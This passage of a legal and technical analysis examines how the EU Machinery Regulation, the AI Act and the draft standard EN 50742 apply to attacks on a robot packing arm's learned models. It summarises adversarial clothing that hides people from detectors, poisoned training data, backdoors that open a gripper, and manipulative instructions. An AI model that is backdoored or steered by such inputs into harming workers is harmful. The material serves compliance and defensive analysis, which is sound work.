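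The drafting history is also inconclusive. An earlier version of the list covered all "software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems". The legislators narrowed it, and recital 55 explains that they wanted to exclude conventional software, but this doesn't show that they also wanted to exclude trained networks.

The wording seems to favour the narrow reading, but the stated reasons seem to favour the broad one. Security gives the broad reading some further support, because adversarial clothing works on a fixed detector and a backdoor planted in training remains after the model is frozen. An attacker could also poison the data of a system that keeps learning after sale, but freezing the model doesn't prevent the other attacks.

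#### The Commission's guide and the notified bodies

An answer would be expected in the guide to the Regulation, which a group of national authorities, industry representatives and other experts is drafting for the European Commission. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) planned to have first texts on AI by 12 January 2026. Its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded a "wide variety of positions" among the AI experts, whose leader had written a base proposal for them to comment on.

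IBF Solutions, a company that sells compliance software, keeps a running account titled *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. According to that account, the Commission's machinery experts endorsed four chapters of the guide on 5 November 2026, including one on corruption. They did not endorse the chapter on AI safety functions because the editorial group had not fully approved it.

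The chapter would not be legally binding even if it were finished. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe the guide as purely supportive. Authorities and notified bodies will probably follow it, but a court could read the Regulation differently.

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) includes two sheets on items 5 and 6. One confirms that under item 6 a notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the complete machine. The other covers the competence a notified body needs and relies on an article of the AI Act that has since stopped applying directly to machinery. Neither sheet defines "self-evolving".

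Early on, four European associations representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment asked the Commission to postpone items 5 and 6 until at least 24 months after the guide had settled how to interpret them, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected in November 2025, arguing that outside assessment is crucial where AI performs a safety function and that delay would increase uncertainty. The associations dropped the request from their updated paper in March 2026 without giving a reason.

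Meanwhile, a manufacturer has to choose a reading, and for an arm whose person detector is all that protects people at the bench, wrongly choosing the broad one is much less serious than wrongly choosing the narrow one. If the manufacturer follows the narrow reading and a court later prefers the broad one, it has sold machines without a compulsory certificate, however safe they are. If it follows the broad reading and the court prefers the narrow one, it has paid for an assessment it didn't need, and the notified bodies' sheet limits that assessment to the camera system.

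### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed

Annex I to the AI Act, which is separate from the Machinery Regulation's Annex I, sorts EU product laws into two sections. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A, alongside the product law. Most of those duties don't apply directly to products under Section B, so legislators write corresponding requirements into the product law instead.

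The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Only a few of the AI Act's provisions still apply to high-risk systems in machines, mainly the classification rule and an article on testing in real-world conditions.

The European Union requires the Commission to add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are binding rules the Commission adopts under a power granted by a regulation. These rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on robustness and cybersecurity, and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

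That deadline allows less time than it seems, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another two. If the Commission adopted one in May 2028 and neither objected, it could still apply on time, but manufacturers would have only a few weeks between the final text and the date it applies.

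In the meantime, a high-risk system that follows harmonised standards written for the AI Act is presumed to conform with Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems". This presumption offers little at present because the Commission has not yet added the specific requirements it relates to, and the standards are only beginning to appear. According to IBF Solutions, the first reference to one appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. That standard, EN 18286, covers a company's quality management, so it contains no test of whether a person detector can withstand a printed pattern.

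The disputed and undefined term "self-evolving" also determines who checks the packing arm's camera model before sale and whether the model must ever meet rules written for AI. The delegated acts will cover only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and the camera model can be high-risk only if the arm needs third-party assessment. The arm needs that assessment only if the model falls under item 6. On the narrow reading of "self-evolving", it doesn't, so the new AI requirements won't apply to it.

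### The dispute over the move

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, and machine builders' associations supported the transfer, mainly because the same vision system could otherwise fall under two laws with overlapping requirements. The legislators accepted this argument, citing possible overlaps and the specific nature of the machinery sector. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the benefit as one assessment for a manufacturer that might otherwise have needed separate ones for the AI component and the machine. It presents the change as a reorganisation of duties whose effect will depend on the content of the delegated acts.

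The ETUC opposed the transfer. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) illustrate the confederation's case with a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but there is no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork, and that the transfer replaces known duties with a promise. They also think standards can't fill the gap, because standards explain how to meet legal requirements but can't create them.

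They are right about the existing mechanisms, since the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744 list three articles of the AI Act that let a company cover AI-specific risks in the risk and quality management it already does. The Commission must reflect the "relevant" requirements and ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act, but this wording leaves room for argument about what is relevant to a machine.

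Other parts of the ETUC's case are weaker. Ståhl and Romani write that the Machinery Regulation contains no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's. The Regulation has nothing as detailed on training data, but it does include items 5 and 6 and the requirement on self-evolving control systems. They also fear that narrowing "safety component" further could push AI-supported braking out of the high-risk class. The July amendment didn't do this, because a braking system meets both parts of the test by having a protective purpose and endangering people if it fails.

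The AI Act's duties for AI in products were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for every sector. The duties for a lift with a high-risk safety component therefore start on the same day as those for a robot arm. If the Commission meets its deadline, moving machinery to Section B won't make workers wait longer for protection. The move does leave robot manufacturers without a text of the requirements that will apply in 2028, which lift manufacturers already have.

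### The timetable

| From | What starts to apply | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act | An explicit duty in machinery law to design against attack, because the 2006 Directive still governs new machines |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its requirements on corruption and items 5 and 6 | An agreed meaning of "self-evolving", the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties, and detailed requirements for AI |
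| 11 December 2027 | The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act | Detailed requirements for AI in machinery |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | AI requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation | Cover for learned components outside the high-risk class |

IBF Solutions lists 20 January 2027 as the corrected date for the Machinery Regulation, though some older material gives 14 January. It also notes that member states may not block machines that were lawfully on the market under the old Directive before then. The date applies to each individual machine rather than to the model, so two identical packing arms can fall under different laws if the manufacturer supplies one on 19 January and the other a week later. An arm already at work in a factory doesn't need a new assessment merely because the date has passed.

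The gap of nearly eleven months between the start of the Machinery Regulation and the start of the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties has caused the most disagreement. The four manufacturers' associations wanted the corruption and control-system requirements to wait until 11 December 2027 so that companies could prepare for both laws together. IBF Solutions reports their estimate that compliance costs more than one million euros for each platform architecture, with some manufacturers facing an additional five million. The ETUC replied that hazards from remote access were not new, and that companies that had done nothing since the Regulation was published would not use extra time well. At the April 2026 meeting, the European Commission foresaw no delay, and the July amendments did not change the date.

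The associations had a point about standards. At the same meeting, the standards organisations said they expected to publish EN 50742, the standard on protection against corruption, in October 2026 and were trying to get it cited in the Official Journal before January. That would leave very little time to redesign a control system. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises basing the risk assessment on current technical standards until harmonised ones are available, and also considering the state of science and technology to avoid liability. For a camera model, that would presumably include the published experiments with adversarial clothing.

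Annex I, the list that contains items 5 and 6, may change. According to IBF Solutions, the Commission must report to the European Parliament on Annex I by 20 July 2028, less than two weeks before the AI requirements have to apply. The Commission can add, remove or move categories by delegated act, so it could eventually settle the status of fixed models by rewriting the two items.

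## Checking the Machinery Regulation's wording against each kind of attack

Two sections of Annex III deal with deliberate attacks on a machine. Section 1.1.9 ("Protection against corruption") concerns what somebody does to the machine's connections, software and data. Section 1.2.1, on control systems, mostly concerns whether the machine becomes dangerous as a result. A printed jacket can make a robot arm dangerous without changing its connections, software or data, so an attack can fall under one section but not the other.

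Both sections apply to machines with and without learned components. Only one group of rules in section 1.2.1 depends on the disputed term "self-evolving".

### Section 1.1.9, clause by clause

The EU Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to design a machine so that connecting another device to it, directly or through a remote device that communicates with it, "does not lead to a hazardous situation". This covers maintenance laptops, operators' tablets and update servers. The regulation does not qualify this duty with words such as "adequate" or "foreseeable", and the duty applies whether or not the person making the connection means harm.

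The second paragraph covers hardware that transmits signals or data and is relevant to connecting to or accessing safety-critical software. The manufacturer must protect this hardware adequately against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in it. A network port or radio module clearly fits. The arm's camera is a doubtful case, because it sends data to critical software but doesn't give anyone access to that software in the ordinary sense.

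The third paragraph matters most for a learned component. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the essential requirements, and protect them adequately against corruption. The camera model's weights are critical whether they count as software or data. The distance at which the arm stops and the live images sent to the model are also critical. An intruder who alters those images in transit, as in the knife experiment in *ANNIE*, has therefore corrupted critical data.

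Because the manufacturer has to identify critical software, it must also decide whether to list the motion model. It can perhaps leave the model off if the camera model and the stop circuit protect people whatever the motion model does, but it should list the model if the arm relies on it to refuse dangerous instructions.

It is less clear whether "data" includes the recordings used for training. This paragraph, unlike the next two, doesn't refer to software "installed" on the machine, which gives some support to a wider reading. The camera model's performance also depends on its training data. But Annex III regulates the design and construction of machines, so a rule about files on a contractor's computer would be odd there.

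The fourth paragraph requires the machine to be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely. The fifth requires it to collect evidence of interventions in its software and of changes to the software or its configuration. These duties would help reveal that someone had replaced the camera model or shortened the stopping distance, provided the machine computes the version label from the file itself. They would not reveal a backdoor planted during training, and neither would an integrity check.

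The Regulation doesn't define "corruption", and practitioners tend to read the section as a rule about networks. IBF Solutions takes it to cover all interfaces and Internet connections, and says the accompanying standard, EN 50742, aims to protect control functions from "external unauthorised interference". *Converging Safety and Security* (2026), a paper on wireless communication in factories, similarly emphasises connectivity and data integrity. These readings fit an intruder on the update server better than they fit poisoned recordings, because the contractor who supplied the recordings had the manufacturer's permission to supply them.

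### Section 1.2.1 and the machine's behaviour

Section 1.2.1 opens with a general duty to design control systems so that they prevent hazardous situations. Point (a) requires them to withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that would make the machine dangerous. Engineers traditionally think of external influences as heat, moisture or electrical interference, and the European Union has in effect added attackers to that list.

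Point (a) doesn't require the attacker to connect or modify anything. Control systems must withstand external influences, including malicious attempts by third parties, but only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks". The Regulation also doesn't define "third parties". A stranger or a data contractor seems to qualify, but a malicious maintenance technician may not, because Annex III counts people who adjust and maintain a machine as operators. An insider's attack could still count as an external influence, since third-party attempts are only one example.

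Under points (b) and (c), faults and errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, even if nobody could have foreseen the fault or error or someone caused it on purpose.

#### Learning and changes to the rules

Point (d) requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. For the camera model, these would presumably include the distances, lighting and clothing with which it can reliably find people. Point (d) also prohibits the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules, including during the machine's "learning phase", if the changes could lead to a hazardous situation.

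If the arm kept learning at the customer's factory and someone slipped poisoned recordings into the data, any resulting dangerous behaviour would be a change the machine generated during learning, which point (d) prohibits. Poisoning the training data before sale fits point (d) less well, because the machine doesn't yet exist and has no settings to modify. Point (d) also doesn't mention outsiders, so an intruder who shortens the stopping distance falls more naturally under section 1.1.9.

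Read strictly, point (d) makes it very hard to let a safety function keep learning while the machine is in use. The manufacturer would have to show in advance that nothing the function could learn would be dangerous, or build in limits that learning can't change.

#### Extra rules for self-evolving systems

Three further rules apply to control systems whose behaviour or logic is self-evolving and which manufacturers design to work with different degrees of autonomy:

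- They must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- They must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe.

The rule on task and movement space is unusually strict because it has no exception for unforeseeable causes. The arm in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* that moved a blue cup instead of following its instruction had gone outside its task, although it probably stayed within its normal reach. What the rule requires depends on how the manufacturer defines the task, which is easier to leave vague than the movement space. An authority could check whether a machine kept to "pack the listed parts into boxes", but "handle objects as instructed" would permit almost anything the motion model does.

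However, the rule does not protect against a jacket that hides its wearer from an arm's camera model. The arm keeps packing parts within its permitted space and can hit the wearer while performing exactly its defined task.

For a system that keeps learning, the duty to keep the machine correctable may be the hardest of the three to meet. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves after deployment, finds that robot-safety standards are written for fixed behaviour certified in advance, and that there is no agreed way to audit a learned change afterwards. According to the survey, changes are easier to audit when they occur outside the model's weights, such as in a separate add-on module. A manufacturer could also keep earlier versions to restore, but someone would first have to notice that the new behaviour was dangerous.

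#### Points that need particular attention

Section 1.2.1 also lists points to which manufacturers must pay particular attention. One is that the machine must not drop or eject anything it is holding, which is directly relevant to the backdoor in *AttackVLA* that opens the gripper. Another is that nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. That protects against a motion model that delays the command, but not against a deceived camera model, which never gives one.

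### The four routes against the clauses

The table applies these clauses to the packing arm, assuming that both models are fixed before sale.

| Clause | Through a connection | Through supplied data or models | Through the sensors | Through instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.9, corruption | Clearly covered: the attacker alters software, settings or data | Arguably covered: training data may be critical data, but the manufacturer installs the tampered model itself | Not covered: the attacker connects and alters nothing | Arguably covered: only if the instruction comes from a connected device |
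| 1.2.1(a), malicious attempts | Clearly covered: intrusion through a network is a well-known threat | Arguably covered: the tampering comes before the machine exists, but a trigger acts on it from outside | Arguably covered: a pattern is an external influence, but its foreseeability is open to dispute | Arguably covered: a command is an external influence, but the speaker may be an operator |
| 1.2.1(b) and (c), faults and errors | Arguably covered: altered software behaves wrongly, though 1.1.9 fits better | Arguably covered: a backdoor is a defect in the model from the start | Arguably covered: the pattern exploits a weakness already in the model | Arguably covered: obeying a dangerous command may be an error in logic |
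| 1.2.1(d), changes and learning | Arguably covered: only if the attacker acts through an operator's controls | Arguably covered: "learning phase" may not include training before sale | Not covered: no setting or rule changes | Not covered: an ordinary command changes no setting or rule |
| Task and movement space, if the arm counts as self-evolving | Clearly covered: the cause doesn't matter | Clearly covered: the cause doesn't matter | Arguably covered: a patch that diverts the arm, but not a jacket that hides a person | Arguably covered: it depends on how broadly the manufacturer defines the task |

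The paragraph of section 1.1.9 on connections arguably applies if someone types a dangerous command on a connected tablet, but not if they speak the same command into the arm's microphone. The danger to a person at the bench is the same, but in the second case no device has connected to the machine.

### A printed jacket in front of the camera

An adversarial input is the hardest case for the Regulation to cover. The camera records the jacket accurately and the data reaches the model unaltered, so only the model's conclusion is wrong. To apply section 1.1.9, a manufacturer or authority would have to argue that the jacket corrupts the image data. False laser returns sent to a lidar fit the section slightly better, since the measurements themselves are false and the laser could be said to "communicate" with the machine, but this reading still stretches a section written about connected devices.

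Point (a) of section 1.2.1 fits much better. The jacket acts on the control system from outside, somebody intends harm, and the arm fails to stop for a person within reach. Point (a) would still apply if an attacker had given the jacket to a wearer who knew nothing about the pattern. It also covers unintended external influences, so a pattern that caused the same failure by coincidence would count too. The remaining questions are whether the attack was reasonably foreseeable and how much resistance was appropriate.

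Another argument does not depend on foreseeability. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, treats adversarial examples as generally a sign of weaknesses in the model that also matter when there is no attack. If so, the jacket exposes an error that was already in the camera model when the manufacturer sold it. Point (c) requires that errors in the control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations, whoever discovers them.

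Point (c) allows errors in logic as long as they don't lead to hazardous situations, so a detector that sometimes misses people is acceptable if something else stops the arm in time. This answers a manufacturer who might argue that "logic" must mean programmed rules because every detector sometimes misses someone, and no learned detector could comply if each miss were an error in logic.

The case is stronger because the list of points needing particular attention requires protective devices to "remain fully effective or give a stop command". Annex III defines a protective device as a device, other than a guard, that reduces risk, so the arm's camera system should qualify. When the jacket fools the camera system, the system is no longer effective and gives no stop command.

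Section 1.2.1 probably covers the jacket. The manufacturer's best textual argument against this probably comes from section 1.2.5, on operating modes. When someone runs a machine with a guard open or a protective device disabled, the mode selector must prevent "voluntary or involuntary action" on the sensors from operating hazardous functions. The manufacturer could argue that the legislators wrote an explicit rule about deliberate interference with sensors only for this situation, so section 1.2.1 does not cover it. But the general wording of point (a) of section 1.2.1 includes malicious attempts, and a specific rule elsewhere is a weak reason to read an exception into it.

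According to IBF Solutions, the chapter on corruption in the European Commission's guide covers section 1.1.9 and, in section 1.2.1, point (a) and point (f), which concerns logs. The chapter is provisional and leaves point (d) and the rules on self-evolving systems to be covered elsewhere. The drafters seem to have found section 1.1.9 easier than section 1.2.1. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2026) reported that its text on section 1.1.9 was ready, but its text on section 1.2.1 was still under discussion.

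### How much protection is enough?

Even where a clause covers an attack, the manufacturer has to decide how much protection to provide. "Adequately protected" can't mean unbreakable. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly, 2022) calls it a basic assumption of the field that "there will never be a perfect defence".

Recital 25 calls for proportionate measures that are limited to protecting the safety of the product. The Unitree humanoid sent sensor and status data to remote servers without notifying its operator. This transfer may have broken other laws, but section 1.1.9 wouldn't prohibit it unless it made the robot dangerous. But a machine needs strong protection against an outsider switching off its person detection, even if no confidential data is at stake.

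The risk assessment provides a rough scale for how much protection is needed, since Annex III defines risk as a combination of the probability of an injury and its severity. A camera model that is the only safeguard between a worker and a fast, heavy arm needs more protection than one that slows a light arm already unable to exert much force. Under Recital 49, manufacturers should also take account of technical and economic requirements and of the state of the art when they build the machine. Digital signatures for updates are cheap and widely available, so a manufacturer that lets the arm accept unsigned weights would struggle to argue that the weights are adequately protected. No comparably simple measure exists for training data.

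#### Which attacks are reasonably foreseeable?

The Regulation defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in terms of readily predictable human behaviour, but it doesn't define a reasonably foreseeable malicious attempt. One approach is to ask how much skill the attacker needs. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the Cyber Resilience Act, reports that AI agents have broken into consumer robots and a production humanoid. It concludes that attacks which used to require detailed knowledge of robots "can now be run by anyone". The evidence comes from the same family of agents that the paper recommends for defence, and it concerns intrusion, not printed patterns. But it undermines the argument that only a handful of experts could have carried out an attack.

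The published clothing experiments make it hard for a manufacturer to claim that nobody could have thought of an attack through the sensors, although it is less clear whether anyone would try one at a packing bench. The word "reasonably" allows an authority to expect the manufacturer to deal with a pattern that works against a widely used open detector, but to accept that a pattern requiring the weights of a secret model was too remote.

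The answer can also change while a design stays the same, because the essential requirements apply to each machine when the manufacturer places it on the market. An attack that was obscure when the first packing arm was placed on the market may be widely known by the time the thousandth is.

#### When no complete defence exists

General Principle 3 of Annex III requires the manufacturer to design the machine to approach an objective as far as possible when the state of the art can't yet meet it. This seems to fit adversarial inputs well, since none of the defended detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested could reliably find people in adversarial clothing.

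But section 1.2.1 sets its objective for the control system and the machine it controls, not for the neural network alone. No known training method makes a detector immune to printed patterns, but a laser scanner or a limit on the arm's force may protect the person without relying on the detector. A manufacturer that used only a camera because it was cheaper would probably struggle to rely on General Principle 3. Its argument would be stronger if the arm's intended use ruled out the alternatives, for example because people and the arm have to handle the same parts together.

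### The conflict with recital 69

Recital 69 raises a more basic objection, because it treats a machine as non-compliant only under conditions of use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Sabotage is unlawful, so the recital, taken literally, would mean that no attack could show a machine to be non-compliant.

That reading is hard to accept because it would leave the words "malicious attempts" in section 1.2.1 without effect, along with the references to intentional corruption and illegitimate interventions in section 1.1.9. Courts use recitals to interpret ambiguous provisions, but a recital can't cancel a binding provision. Recital 51 also supports the opposite reading, since according to it the European Union included essential requirements to address malicious actions by third parties.

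The two texts can be reconciled because recital 69 is about conditions of use. A person's presence at the packing bench is a lawful and predictable condition of use. The attack happens to the control system under that condition, and point (a) requires the system to withstand it. On this view, the manufacturer has to protect a worker whom a tampered arm might hit, but not a burglar who climbs onto the arm at night.

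At most, a manufacturer could probably use recital 69 to argue that only "readily predictable" attacks count as reasonably foreseeable. Point (a) would still apply, but this reading could exclude many of the more elaborate laboratory attacks.

### The AI Act's list of attacks

Article 15(5) of the AI Act names several attacks that the Machinery Regulation leaves to interpretation. As quoted in the legal analysis *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the article requires measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components (model poisoning), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Article 15 no longer applies directly to machines, but the Commission must add its relevant requirements to Annex III.

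For the packing arm, the list would remove two of the largest doubts. A manufacturer could no longer argue that training recordings fall outside the law because they aren't in the machine, or that a jacket is irrelevant because it changes no software. It is less certain that the list covers jailbreaks, although an instruction designed to make the motion model accept a dangerous task resembles an input designed to make a model err.

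Sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 do not clearly cover confidentiality attacks. Copying the camera model's weights corrupts nothing and does not immediately make the arm more dangerous. But a copy lets the attacker design patterns against that exact model, and several of the experimental attacks were much less effective without such access. The AI Act covers this preparatory step, while machinery law does so only if a manufacturer or authority treats secrecy as part of protecting safety.

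Legal scholars disagree about how much the AI Act's wording achieves. In 2022 Ludvigsen and colleagues saw "great hope" in the proposed Act because it tried to address the specific problems of computational law, the use of software to automate legal reasoning. They did not have machinery in mind. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) is more critical of the final version. Ludvigsen argues that its standard of "appropriate" cybersecurity is weaker than the state of the art, and calls this choice surprising and out of line with other EU security laws. He finds that the list in Article 15(5) comes close to best practice, but considers it unknown how anyone will comply, because several of the attacks it lists are hard technical problems.

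*Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 15 is broad enough to address many kinds of manipulation, but that its list of vulnerabilities is poorly suited to AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The paper adds that the Act's general duty to manage foreseeable misuse only partly makes up for this. A motion model that turns spoken instructions into movement is much like such an agent, so a list copied word for word into machinery law might fit it badly from the start.

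The AI Act both names adversarial attacks and, more like section 1.2.1, regulates their results. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) counts at least 20 duties on security, safety and robustness in the Act, only one of which explicitly requires protection against adversarial attacks. Others, such as the duty to report serious incidents, cover attacks through their consequences.

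### What "reflected" could require

The European Union instructs the Commission to ensure that the relevant AI Act requirements "are reflected" in Annex III. The Commission could do this in at least three ways.

It could copy Article 15(5) almost word for word. This would be the safest way to keep protection consistent with the AI Act, but it would also bring in the phrase "where appropriate" and a list of attacks that may soon be out of date. Or it could write a result-based rule and leave the list of attacks to standards. The rule could say, for example, that neither manipulated training data nor manipulated inputs may cause a hazardous situation. That would suit the rest of Annex III and might be stricter than Article 15(5).

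The Commission does not seem free to simply declare that sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 already reflect Article 15, since it must amend Annex III "by adding" health and safety requirements. Recital 37 of the amending regulation also describes the AI Act as complementing product laws, and includes vulnerability to third-party attacks among the risks specific to AI. The legislators would have had little reason to ask for more on this point if the existing sections had been enough.

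The Commission's handling of confidentiality attacks would show how much discretion it has. It must reflect only the "relevant" requirements, and the new rules must concern health and safety. It could leave out model theft as a commercial matter, or include it because stolen weights make attacks on people easier. Including it fits the experimental evidence better.

The Commission will also have to decide how the delegated act should treat the Cyber Resilience Act. According to recital 19 of the amending regulation, a high-risk AI system that meets that Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, in so far as its declaration of conformity covers them. If the delegated act takes the same approach, its effect will depend largely on how authorities interpret "in so far as", because a declaration based on secure updates and access controls would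 give little evidence that a system can withstand attacks using printed patterns.

### Is the wording specific enough to enforce?

The argument for the existing wording is that it regulates results, which stay relevant as attacks change. Section 1.2.1 didn't need amending when researchers moved from printed patches to triggers based on the position of a robot arm's joints. A manufacturer can't avoid its obligations because a new attack is missing from a list. General terms can also lead to practical checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) links the broad robustness requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act to methods such as stress testing, fault injection and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

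Critics of such wording answer that a list of methods doesn't define when a product has passed. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the AI Act's definition of robustness and the related provisions are still not specific enough, and that it is uncertain how much detail the standards will supply. According to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), terms such as "appropriate" and "reasonably foreseeable", without technical requirements, leave companies to devise their own measures and then justify them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, a compliance checklist published in November 2026, still asks which numerical threshold corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness.

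These critics are discussing the AI Act, and their objection is somewhat weaker for machinery, because an inspector can see whether an arm stops before it reaches a person, whereas nobody can observe a model's "robustness" without first choosing a measure. An authority could put the adversarial clothing on a test dummy, move it towards the arm and measure the distance at which the arm stops.

The wording is also vague about which clothing patterns the arm must handle. If the arm stops for people wearing three published patterns but not for someone wearing a fourth that the authority designed, the manufacturer will say the fourth wasn't reasonably foreseeable. The authority has no threshold to cite, and a court might settle the matter only after someone has been hurt. The manufacturer also can't know before sale how many patterns it needs to test.

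Parts of section 1.1.9 are much easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether the arm displays its software version, then change a setting and see whether the machine records the change. Authorities with limited time and few machine-learning specialists are likely to start with such checks. These checks would catch poor protection against intruders, but an arm could pass all of them and still fail to stop for someone because of the jacket that person is wearing.

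## Assessing the threat to a machine's safety functions

The Machinery Regulation requires "adequate" protection against corruption but gives manufacturers no method for deciding what is adequate. A new European standard, EN 50742, sets one out. CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, released a full draft for comment in December 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, CENELEC had dealt with the comments by 5 October 2026, and a revised final draft was with the national standards bodies for a formal vote. The standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

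The drafters wanted one method for almost everything that counts as machinery. *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* (Stein and Sonnenburg, 2025) mentions cordless screwdrivers, machine tools and lifting platforms. The draft addresses section 1.1.9 of the Regulation's Annex III and two points of section 1.2.1, on malicious attempts and logs. It leaves the reliability of the control system to the older standards that define performance levels.

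### Starting from the ordinary risk assessment

A manufacturer first carries out the usual risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. For the packing arm, this produces a list of hazards, such as a hand crushed against the bench, and a list of the safety functions that deal with them. The threat assessment then asks whether someone could defeat those functions by tampering with the machine. It has five steps:

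1. Identify the software, data and interfaces on which each safety function depends.
2. Describe the security context, meaning the protection that the machine's surroundings provide.
3. Rate how easily an attack through each interface could succeed.
4. Assign a safety-related security level (SRSL) to each safety function.
5. Choose protective measures for that level and check that they don't make the machine less safe.

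For the arm, the first step would be to identify the camera model's weights, the stopping distances, the link from the camera, the maintenance port and the update connection. CENELEC defines a connection as any link that can exchange information, and its examples include a single wire, a card reader and power supply wires.

The security context covers who may do what to the machine, and under which conditions. *Security-Anforderungen der Maschinenverordnung* (Traxler, 2026), a presentation for machine builders, gives the example of a maintenance technician who may change parameters while an operator may only start and stop the machine. A manufacturer can describe this context too optimistically, for example by writing in the instructions that the arm belongs on a trusted network, rating the threat accordingly and leaving the arm itself unchanged. German test bodies already check for this.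 Their checklist, DGUV's *Grundsätze für die Prüfung und Zertifizierung des Schutzes vor Korrumpierung* (2026), which they based on the draft, includes a question on whether the documented context is plausible.

When the assessment reveals a vulnerability, the manufacturer must remove it if possible, for example by disabling a port that only the developers needed. Otherwise, the manufacturer must reduce it and tell the user how to guard against whatever remains. ISO 12100 deals with hazards in much the same order, starting with safer design, then guards, then warnings.

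The fifth step includes the check because security measures take time to run. If encrypting the camera's messages delays the stop command by 50 milliseconds, someone walking towards the arm gets about 8 centimetres closer before it reacts. The manufacturer would have to lengthen the stopping distance to match.

### Rating an attack and choosing a level

The draft suggests three factors for the rating. Exposure is how easily someone can reach the interface, and the window of opportunity is when and for how long they can reach it. Attacker capability is what a likely attacker can do, and IBF Solutions describes this factor as a comparison between that capability and the effort the attack would take. Together, the three factors give an attack potential, which can be low, moderate, significant or critical.

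The draft defines four levels, SRSL0 to SRSL3, and IBF Solutions gives the same four. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, lists five ("SRSL Levels 0–4") in its course description *prEN 50742*, probably by mistake.

SRSL0 is for safety functions that are completely isolated, and it adds no requirements. The other three levels work as follows:

| | SRSL1 | SRSL2 | SRSL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack potential | Low | Moderate | Significant or critical, for example with an internet connection |
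| People and devices that can intervene | Must prove their identity | Must prove their identity | Must each have a unique identity |
| Changes to software or settings | Need authorisation | Need authorisation | Need specific privileges |
| Stored software and settings | Checked at start-up | Checked at start-up and periodically | Same, with cryptographic checks |
| Origin of new software | No requirement | Verified at installation | Verified at installation with signatures or an equivalent |
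| Messages between parts | Checked for changes | Checked for changes | Cryptographic protocols that reject altered or replayed messages |
| Incoming data | Must be within set limits | Must also have the right format, type and meaning | Must also make sense in context |

If an injury would be reversible, the manufacturer may use SRSL1 for a moderate attack potential and SRSL2 for a significant one. If a safety function has several interfaces, the DGUV checklist requires the manufacturer to base the level on the highest attack potential among them.

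### The packing arm in two settings

Suppose one packing arm works in a cell with no link to any outside network. Once a year, a technician updates it from a USB stick, through a port behind a locked panel. An identical arm in another factory has a permanent internet connection, which the manufacturer uses for updates and remote maintenance. Both arms are heavy and fast enough to cause permanent injury, so the exception for reversible harm doesn't apply.

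All the ratings in this table, and the levels that follow from them, are illustrations. The standard has its own scales in an annex.

| | Isolated cell | Remotely serviced arm |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest way in | The USB port | The internet connection |
| Exposure | Low | High |
| Window of opportunity | One visit a year | Permanent |
| Attacker capability | Moderate | High |
| Attack potential | Low | Significant |
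| Level for the camera-based stop | SRSL1 | SRSL3 |
| Level for an emergency stop wired directly to the power supply | SRSL0 | SRSL0 |

An inexpensive design change can reduce the risk and change these results. If someone at the factory has to turn a key before the manufacturer can connect, the window for an attack shrinks from all year to a few hours, and the attack potential might fall to moderate. The camera-based stop would then need SRSL2.

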